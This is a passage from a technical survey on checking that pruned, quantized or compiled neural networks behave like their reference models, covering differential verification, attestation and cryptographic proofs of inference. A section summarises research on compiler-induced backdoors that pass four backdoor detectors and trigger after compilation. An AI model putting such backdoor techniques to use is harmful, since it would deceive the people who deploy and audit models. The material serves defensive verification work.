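Lower precision can also remove an ability. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) tests a mathematical limit on one-layer transformers that decide whether two strings of $m$ bits are equal. The task is impossible for a transformer with $H$ attention heads, dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision if $H(d+1)p < m$. A transformer with two heads and dimension 4 therefore cannot compare 50-bit strings at 4 bits of precision, but the limit does not rule this out at 5 bits.

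### Three definitions of "close enough"

Let $f$ be the reference network, $g$ the changed one and $X$ the set of inputs. Three properties are common:

- **Bounded difference:** for every input in $X$, no output of $g$ differs from that of $f$ by more than $\varepsilon$.
- **Same top class:** for every input in $X$, both networks give the highest score to the same class.
- **Same top class when the reference is confident:** whenever $f$ gives a class a probability of at least $\delta$, $g$ ranks that class first.

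A bound on the difference between two networks' outputs suits networks that output quantities, such as a steering angle, where an error of 0.01 has a direct meaning. For a classifier, the bound can be too weak, because a small difference can reverse a near tie, or too strict, because a large difference can leave the decision unchanged.

Requiring the changed network to choose the same top class as the original preserves the decision, but this property rarely holds over a large set of inputs. Pruning usually shifts the boundary between two classes slightly, and a single input between the old and new boundaries violates the property. The property also ignores confidence, so it can hold even if the top class's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51.

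Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proposed the third property, which leaves out inputs near the boundary. If the top class has a probability of at least $\delta$, every other class has at most $1-\delta$, so the top score leads by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$ the lead is about 2.2. As with the choice of the next token, the winner cannot change if each score moves by less than half the lead. A proof that no score moves by more than 1.0 therefore also proves this property for $\delta = 0.9$.

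The third property applies only to inputs on which the reference's confidence reaches $\delta$, so how much it guarantees depends on that confidence. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the property covers fewer inputs. If the reference's confidence never reaches $\delta$ on $X$, every network satisfies the property.

### Early attempts with a solver

In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022), Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues translated both networks into formulas and used Z3 to search for an input that violates the chosen property. The formulas encode each ReLU as two cases, depending on whether its input is negative.

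Z3 took about eight minutes to prove that a network with 1.6 million parameters was equivalent to an identical copy. It was much less successful when the networks differed. When the researchers changed one weight in a digit classifier with only 10 hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters, Z3 proved a bound on the difference in 30 seconds. When they changed two weights, it timed out at 10 minutes. Two networks with 10 ReLUs each have up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Finding a counterexample was easier, since one input is enough.

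Finding a violation of either of the first two properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Teuber and colleagues proved NP-completeness for the top class, and earlier work had proved it for bounded differences.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification takes advantage of the similarity between the two networks. It runs both on the whole input set at once, using ranges instead of single numbers, and keeps a third range for the difference between matching neurons. Suppose a neuron multiplies an incoming value $h$ by $w$ in the reference, while its counterpart multiplies $h'$ by $w'$. Then

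$$wh - w'h' = w(h-h') + (w-w')h'.$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference after it lies between zero and the difference before it. If the network also rounds the values passed between layers to the nearest step, each rounding adds at most half a step to the difference, as long as no value is out of range.

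Take a reference with two hidden neurons and a version whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(1.1x) + \text{ReLU}(-0.9x), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

for inputs $x$ between $-1$ and 1.

If we bound each network separately, the reference's neurons lie between 0 and 1.1 and between 0 and 0.9, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of $y'$, so $y - y'$ lies between $-2$ and 2. This range allows for $y = 2$ and $y' = 0$, which can't happen because both networks receive the same $x$.

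Bounding the difference directly gives a range one tenth as wide. Before ReLU, the first pair of neurons differs by $1.1x - x = 0.1x$ and the second by $-0.9x + x = 0.1x$. Each difference therefore lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and ReLU cannot widen that range. Adding the two gives a difference between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

The true range is between $-0.1$ and 0.1, because only one neuron is active at a time. An analysis can find this range by splitting the inputs at zero. For positive $x$, the second neuron outputs zero in both networks, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1. For negative $x$, it lies between $-0.1$ and 0. Bounding each network separately gains much less from the same split, since it still allows a difference between $-1$ and 1.1 for positive $x$.

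Teuber and colleagues' tool VeryDiff replaces plain ranges with zonotopes, which describe each value as a linear function of the inputs plus error terms. Subtracting one zonotope from another cancels their shared dependence on $x$, but not the separate error term that approximating each ReLU adds. In the example, subtracting separate zonotopes gives a range from $-1.1$ to $1.1$, which is still far wider than the direct bound.

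If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, VeryDiff halves the input set along the dimension it estimates matters most, then checks each half. It also tries individual inputs to find a counterexample. Splitting only the inputs does not guarantee an answer. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the problem according to the states of paired neurons. It reports tests on 817 aircraft and image benchmark problems, some of which compare one network's responses to two inputs.

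The method needs each neuron in one network to match a neuron in the other. If pruning has removed neurons, a tool can keep the match by putting a zero in place of each missing one. A distilled network may have different layers and unrelated weights, so there may be no small differences to track.

### What VeryDiff proved

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. It normally analyses one network, so they joined each pair into a single network. These were the results for three groups of pruned networks:

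| Task | Hidden layers | Property | Queries | VeryDiff proved | α,β-CROWN proved | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Layers of 50 neurons | Difference below 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 2 × 100 | Difference below 1.0 | 701 | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle jets at CERN | 2 × 20 to 2 × 80, and 4 × 20 | Same class when confident | 1,600 | 77 | 18 | 325 |

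The speedups cover only queries that both tools solved, at most 18 for the particle networks. The speedup for digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings reserved 80% of its time for one step. Both tools ran on a single processor thread, so the comparison doesn't show how α,β-CROWN would perform on a GPU.

In the digit test, each query covered one image with either small changes to every pixel or arbitrary changes to between 15 and 24 pixels. The particle queries covered much larger regions, up to three standard deviations in every input. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of those 1,600 queries. This is unsurprising because pruning had cut the accuracy of some of these networks from about 75% to below 50%.

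The longer preprint, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), includes digit classifiers with up to three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights. The researchers removed 21% or 51% of the weights and trained the networks further. VeryDiff proved a bounded difference for 484 of 3,200 queries, compared with 106 when it bounded each network separately and subtracted the bounds.

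Tracking differences did not help to prove that the top class always stays the same. On one set of 1,199 queries, VeryDiff proved 885 with difference tracking and 895 without it. The property covers inputs where the reference network's two highest scores are almost equal, and for these inputs even a tight bound on the difference cannot rule out a change in the top class. Requiring the reference network to be confident excludes these inputs.

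The advantage also shrank when weight changes were larger or when networks had four hidden layers instead of two. In a related result, *MUC-G4* (2025) reused more of a proof about the original network after quantization than after pruning, probably because quantization left more neurons in the same active or inactive state.

VeryDiff's proofs use real arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues left quantized networks out of their tests because none of the available equivalence tools, including their own, properly accounts for floating-point rounding. They point to QEBVerif, a tool designed for quantized networks. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions have been replaced with polynomials so that the networks can run on encrypted data.

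### Allowing a small share of exceptions

A worst-case proof fails if the two networks' outputs differ by more than the limit $\varepsilon$ on even one input. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead proves that the difference stays within $\varepsilon$ for at least a stated share of inputs. The tool tracks differences as VeryDiff does, then uses the average and variance of the resulting bounds to limit the share of inputs where the difference exceeds $\varepsilon$.

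They tested this on an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, pruned by 1% to 15%. Thirty pixels could vary at random. Requiring equivalence on 99.99% of inputs instead of all of them let the pixels vary over a range 9% to 20% wider.

The gain is modest, and the guarantee depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the pixels vary independently and uniformly, most of the images look like noise. Real images could be overrepresented among the exceptions, and an attacker could search for those exceptions.

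### Why language models remain out of reach

An 8-billion-parameter language model has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as VeryDiff's largest digit classifier, but size is only part of the problem. A fully connected layer multiplies values by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the input. The difference between two such products is

$$qk - q'k' = (q-q')k + q'(k-k').$$

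The bound therefore grows with the size of the queries and keys as well as with their differences. Softmax then combines all the scores in each row. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the verification of transformers as underexplored for these reasons. Stacking dozens of layers loosens the bounds further. This problem already makes rounding bounds impractical for deep networks, and 4-bit quantization introduces far larger errors than rounding.

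Choosing the input set is also hard. A box around an image contains similar images, but most points in a box around a text's word vectors do not correspond to any text.

Two papers address parts of the problem. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that when each attention score has a known range, the worst case for softmax occurs with each score at either the lower or upper end of its range. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the bounds for attention. Both help to verify a single transformer, and a method for comparing two could build on them.

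Other work compares individual blocks. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives formulas for how much quantization can change the output of an attention head or a two-layer block, given limits on the inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an algorithm that bounds the difference between one block of a transformer and a more interpretable replacement. Bounding the error in each block does not establish how the errors grow through the rest of the model.

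*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) covers complete quantized transformers, but they have only 11,072 parameters and predict one character at a time. Its statistical guarantee limits the model's average error over 1,115,362 passages of Shakespeare, each 32 characters long. It doesn't limit how much the quantized model differs from the original on any one passage, and it doesn't cover other texts.

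### What benchmark scores and samples show

Developers usually compare a quantized language model's benchmark scores with the original's, but the scores can be equal even when many answers have changed. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, show that if both models have accuracy $a$, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from $\max(0, 2a-1)$ to $a$. At 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%. In the worst case, 20%, each model correctly answers all the questions that the other gets wrong.

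For example, the language model Vicuna and a 6-bit version of it both scored 52% on WinoGrande, a test with two choices per question. They were both correct on only 29.4% of the questions, so they chose different answers on about 45% of them.

Quantization probably explains only part of this gap. Vicuna's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.31 to 9.24 with 8-bit weights but only to 9.35 with one 4-bit format. Such a large increase at 8 bits, the mildest setting, suggests that the researchers tested the original model under different conditions. A score of 52% is also close to what guessing would produce, so the model may have rated the options almost equally on many questions.

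A more sensitive measure compares the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ that the two models give each possible next token:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Developers average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed networks' token probabilities over a sample of texts. It detects shifts that leave the score unchanged, but it does not directly measure how often the chosen token changes. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and quantization swaps them, the chosen token changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the top token's probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.36, but the chosen token stays the same.

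Random sampling can give a statistical bound on how often a change to a network alters its decisions. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no changed decisions, the true rate for prompts from the same source is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence about prompts from another source or rare inputs that an attacker has searched for.

Developers can still use exact methods for the rest of the deployment by making the quantized network the new reference. Equivalence checkers can then compare its graph and kernels with the deployed program, and developers can test separately how much quantization changed the original model.

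This requires knowing that the quantized weights came from the stated original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tries to reproduce published files. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, converting the original weights to 16 bits reproduced the published bits exactly. The quantization step could not be reproduced from the published description, which omitted details such as the precision of each tensor and whether the compiler merged multiplications with additions. In another test, which used the right settings but recomputed the calibration data that guides the rounding, 141 of 335 tensors came out different.

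## From a verified graph to the system that serves users

A system with the right weights, a correct graph and a proof for every kernel can still give users wrong answers. The server also has to load the weights, schedule requests and run machine code on real chips, and a proof about the graph doesn't cover those steps.

### What can still differ

| Source of error | Proof available today | Other evidence |
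|---|---|---|
| Branches that tracing missed | Only if each stored graph has its own proof | Tests that trigger every branch |
| Weight loading | None in general use | Comparing outputs with the model's official release |
| Caching and batching | Vosti's proof, for its own engine | Running a request alone and in a batch |
| Translation from PTX to machine code | None in general use | Running the compiled kernel against a reference |
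| Vendor libraries | Kernel checkers, for some kernels | The vendor's tests, comparisons between GPUs |
| Drivers and chips | None for the complete system | The manufacturer's tests, repeated runs |

Tracing records only one path, so a proof about a graph traced from a short text doesn't cover code that runs only on long texts. Zhan and colleagues describe a real bug of this kind in Phi-3.5, where an input-dependent branch hid the position encoding and the cache behaviour from their tool. Developers could use PyTorch's guards to block every graph that has no proof, but the guards come from unverified code.

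Developers can easily confirm that the server has the right weights file, but it is harder to confirm that the loading code puts each matrix in the right place. The transposed expert weights in gpt-oss-20b were an error of this kind, as was the weight-loading bug that Emerge missed.

Volta, Racer and SentryWard stop at PTX. The assembler ptxas then chooses registers and reorders instructions, and an error there would affect even a kernel with a perfect PTX proof. Berger and colleagues' validator for ARM shows that this kind of step can be checked, but NVIDIA publishes much less about its GPUs' machine code than ARM does about its instruction set. Every proof also depends on the chip behaving as described, so it can't rule out wrong numbers from a defective chip. LARK relies on its GPU model being accurate, for example, and TAO relies on vendor libraries following the floating-point standard.

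### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Random tests can find many accidental errors in these steps but offer little protection against an attacker. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary, unmodified compiler can turn a model that looks harmless into one with a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then gives an answer the attacker chose.

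The researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers (torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. The paper's headline success rate after compilation is 100%, but its detailed results range from 96.6% to 100%, with exactly 100% in 20 of the 36 combinations. On ordinary images, the compiled models predicted the same class as the originals at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the attack.

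The attack also worked 99% of the time on two text classifiers. It could target a single compiler setting. One model responded to the trigger in 99.8% of cases with torch.compile on a GPU but at chance level in the other five settings, so a model that passes testing with one compiler may still be compromised with another. Further training of three compromised models reduced the success rate to between 5% and 24%, still above chance. All of these models were small compared with current language models.

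Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, without modifying them. In 31 models, they found image patterns that made the compiled model's prediction differ from the original's in at least 80% of trials, even with random values in the rest of the image. They call these patterns "natural triggers", but the patterns are weaker than a backdoor. They were found by searching for images on which two classes almost tie, so that compilation changes which class scores higher. An attacker can't choose the resulting class freely, and the patterns were relatively large.

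### Why an average tolerance does not stop an attacker

The compilers in these experiments made no logical mistake. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, TVM simplifies

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad\text{to}\quad 0.1x + 0.2.$$

The two formulas are equal for every real $x$ and differ only in rounding. On 100 random test images per model, ordinary classifiers and their compiled versions differed by less than about 0.000001.

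Such measurements apply only to the inputs tested. If a test averages the difference over a million inputs and a single input is off by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001. Recording the largest difference helps only if the test includes the bad input. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about $10^{462}$ possible patterns, so random testing will practically never produce the one that an attacker already knows to use.

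Proofs over the real numbers don't help either, because the original and compiled programs are equal over the reals, so a correct checker would approve the backdoored program. Limiting each operator's rounding error is also insufficient, since later layers can amplify a small difference. TTrace's measurements suggest that ordinary networks hardly do this, but an attacker who supplies the weights could choose ones that do.

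A proof that the compiled and original models give bit-for-bit equal outputs for every input, or just that they always make the same decision, would rule out the attack, because the compiled model could then have no trigger that the original lacks. A worst-case bound on the difference between their final outputs would protect every input whose top scores are not nearly tied, but such bounds are usually too loose for deep networks. Chen and colleagues consider existing solver-based validation unsuitable because it handles few compiler passes and mainly looks for logical errors. As a precaution, developers can run backdoor detectors on the compiled model as well as the original, although passing them doesn't prove that a model is free of backdoors. None of the equivalence proofs would remove a backdoor that was already in the original model.

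### Did the verified program produce the answer?

A provider could publish a valid proof that its deployed graph is equivalent to the reference, then send half of its users' requests to a cheaper model. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the answers to those requests, so showing which program ran requires separate evidence.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users currently can't check whether the tokens they receive came from the model they requested. A routing service may substitute another model to save money, or an attacker may alter the tokens on their way to the user. Auditors have the same problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proof of which version is running would show whether it is the one that third parties evaluated. The concern is realistic,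 since *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues that found a third of the tested services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

### Hashes and signed builds

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. For large sets of weights, a Merkle tree hashes each block of the file, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Anyone who knows the root can check a single block without the rest of the file. With a million blocks, this takes 20 additional fingerprints.

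In a signed build, the developer signs the hash of the compiled program, and the server accepts only programs with a valid signature. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can compile the published source code and confirm that they get the same hash.

Hashing takes little compute and works for models of any size, but it only identifies a file. It doesn't show that the server ran the file or that the file works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) investigates nonfunctional quantized language models in public registries. A hash check would miss these failures because a broken file still matches its own hash.

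### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the computer's operator. When it starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Users can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before they send a prompt. If the hashed software checks the hash of the weights it loads, the attestation identifies the model too.

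Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested an arrangement that protects both the CPU and the GPUs. With suitable settings, it reduced inference throughput by about 1% to 3%. With standard inference software, throughput fell by 30% to 40%, mostly because instructions to the GPU pass through an encrypted channel and the software sent them one at a time. Training throughput fell by 10% to 13%. The largest model tested had 397 billion parameters. Both researchers work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test security.

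The protection depends on the hardware generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither the GPU's main memory nor the direct links between GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both. Even on the newer B300 servers, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), customers can't yet use attestation to verify the program that manages the connections between GPUs, its configuration or its routing tables.

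Recent incidents had simpler causes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two providers that advertised attested inference and were breached. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the protected software was vulnerable. The program that served the models had a route for updating weights that could also run code, and NEAR AI had not set a password for it. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an attacker reach the program from outside in November 2026. Volunteer reviewers had reported the missing password in August but overlooked the other two flaws. An attestation can correctly identify software that is vulnerable. If that software lets someone replace code or weights after it starts, a measurement taken at launch no longer describes what is running.

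### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs let users check an answer without trusting the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights and the user's prompt produce that answer. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else, so the provider can keep its weights secret.

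A random check can make verification much cheaper than repeating the computation. To test whether $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. With the matrices from the two-device example and $r = (1, 2)$,

$$Br = \begin{bmatrix}17\\23\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A(Br) = \begin{bmatrix}63\\143\end{bmatrix} = Cr.$$

If the provider had claimed 20 instead of 19 for the first entry of $C$, $Cr$ would start with 64 and the test would fail. For $n \times n$ matrices, the test takes $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$. In arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$.

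*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sumcheck, a related but more powerful check that replaces a claim about a layer's output with a claim about the layer's input. The proof works backwards through the model until only claims about the prompt and the committed weights are left.

The method needs exact arithmetic, so Sable replaces the floating-point model with an integer version. Sable works with remainders modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and it has to prove that no intermediate value is large enough to wrap around. Otherwise, an equation that is false for the integers could still hold for their remainders.

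On one GPU, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove Qwen2.5-32B's processing of 4,096 tokens, which costs about 6.4 cents. Across the three models tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary inference with the same integer model. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the earlier system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an inference with the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would reveal a company's secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system currently suits models whose weights are public.

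Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights, and it handles a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. Solberg lists several limits. FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers only the single most probable next token. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. The developers proved the protocol correct in Lean but only tested the C++ and CUDA programs that implement it.

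Cryptographic proofs make many of the earlier gaps irrelevant. If a compiler, driver or chip produces a wrong number, the provider can't construct a valid proof of the result, except with negligible probability. Users still have to trust the verification program, the cryptography and the definition of the integer model. They also need evidence that the integer model is close enough to the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most probable token as the 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the figure was 93.2% on one set of texts and 90.6% on another.

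Song proposes checking the floating-point program directly. The server commits to its intermediate tensors, and the provider then proves that randomly selected operations and tokens are within rounding limits. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sample has at least a one-half chance of exposing the fault. The chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most $2^{-105}$, so a provider that tries $2^{64}$ times has at most a $2^{-41}$ chance of passing the check with such a fault.

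However, the default settings accept an answer even if just under half of the computation is wrong, or just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Reducing this tolerance to 10% increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for proving by a factor of about 6.6. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee, so an attacker could still change one important word. The method is also at an earlier stage than Sable or FlashProve. A proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

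### Statistical audits

An audit of outputs sends prompts to a service and compares the answers with those of the reference model. One test sends the same prompt many times and checks whether the service's answers and the reference model's could come from the same distribution. *One Token Is Enough* needs only single-word answers to prompts such as a request for a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. These audits work on models of any size and don't require the provider's cooperation.

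Output-based checks are better at detecting a completely different model than a subtle change. *Broken on Arrival* cites a study that found them unreliable when a provider serves a quantized version of the model or substitutes another model for only some requests. A provider that recognises the auditor's prompts could also send only those prompts to the correct model.

Other audits examine the computation itself. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores compact hashes of a model's internal values, which can reveal a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Song points out that whoever checks the hashes needs the model's weights, so an ordinary customer of a closed model can't use this method. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies verifiable computation to a small share of requests and reports a throughput loss of less than 1%.

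Checking a small share of requests works well against a provider that cheats often. If a provider uses the wrong model for 10% of requests and an auditor checks 50 at random, the auditor has about a 0.5% chance of missing every case. But such checks are unlikely to catch an attacker who changes one answer in a million.

### A chain of evidence from weights to answer

Suppose a company wants to show that an answer came from a particular reference model. It could combine these methods as follows:

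1. The company publishes the reference graph and a hash of the original weights.
2. If it quantizes the weights, it records every setting so that others can repeat the conversion, and it tests how much the answers change.
3. A graph checker proves that the deployed graph equals the reference over the real numbers.
4. Kernel checkers prove each kernel correct for every permitted tensor shape, and tests or error bounds limit the effect of rounding.
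5. The company compiles the kernels, tests the machine code and signs its hash.
6. The server starts in a trusted execution environment. The measured software checks the hashes of the weights and kernels, and it refuses any graph or shape without a proof.
7. The user sends a fresh random number. The server returns an attestation that contains this number and a public key, then signs the answer with the matching private key.

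Each piece of evidence must identify, by its hash, the exact object that the next step uses. If the checker verifies one version of a kernel and the company signs another, the proof and the signature are both valid, but the proof does not apply to the signed version. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old attestation.

Accidental errors are probably most likely to go undetected in weight loading, the serving engine and the translation from PTX to machine code, where most systems rely on tests. Quantization is also a weak point, because no proof limits how far a large quantized language model's answers can depart from the original's. Against an attacker, the greatest weaknesses are flaws in the attested software and the lack of a useful rounding bound for the whole network, which could allow a compiler-induced backdoor. A cryptographic proof like Sable's could replace steps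 3 to 7 for an integer model, but it would take 41 to 50 times the computing resources of inference. The company would still have to show that the integer model is an acceptable substitute for the reference.
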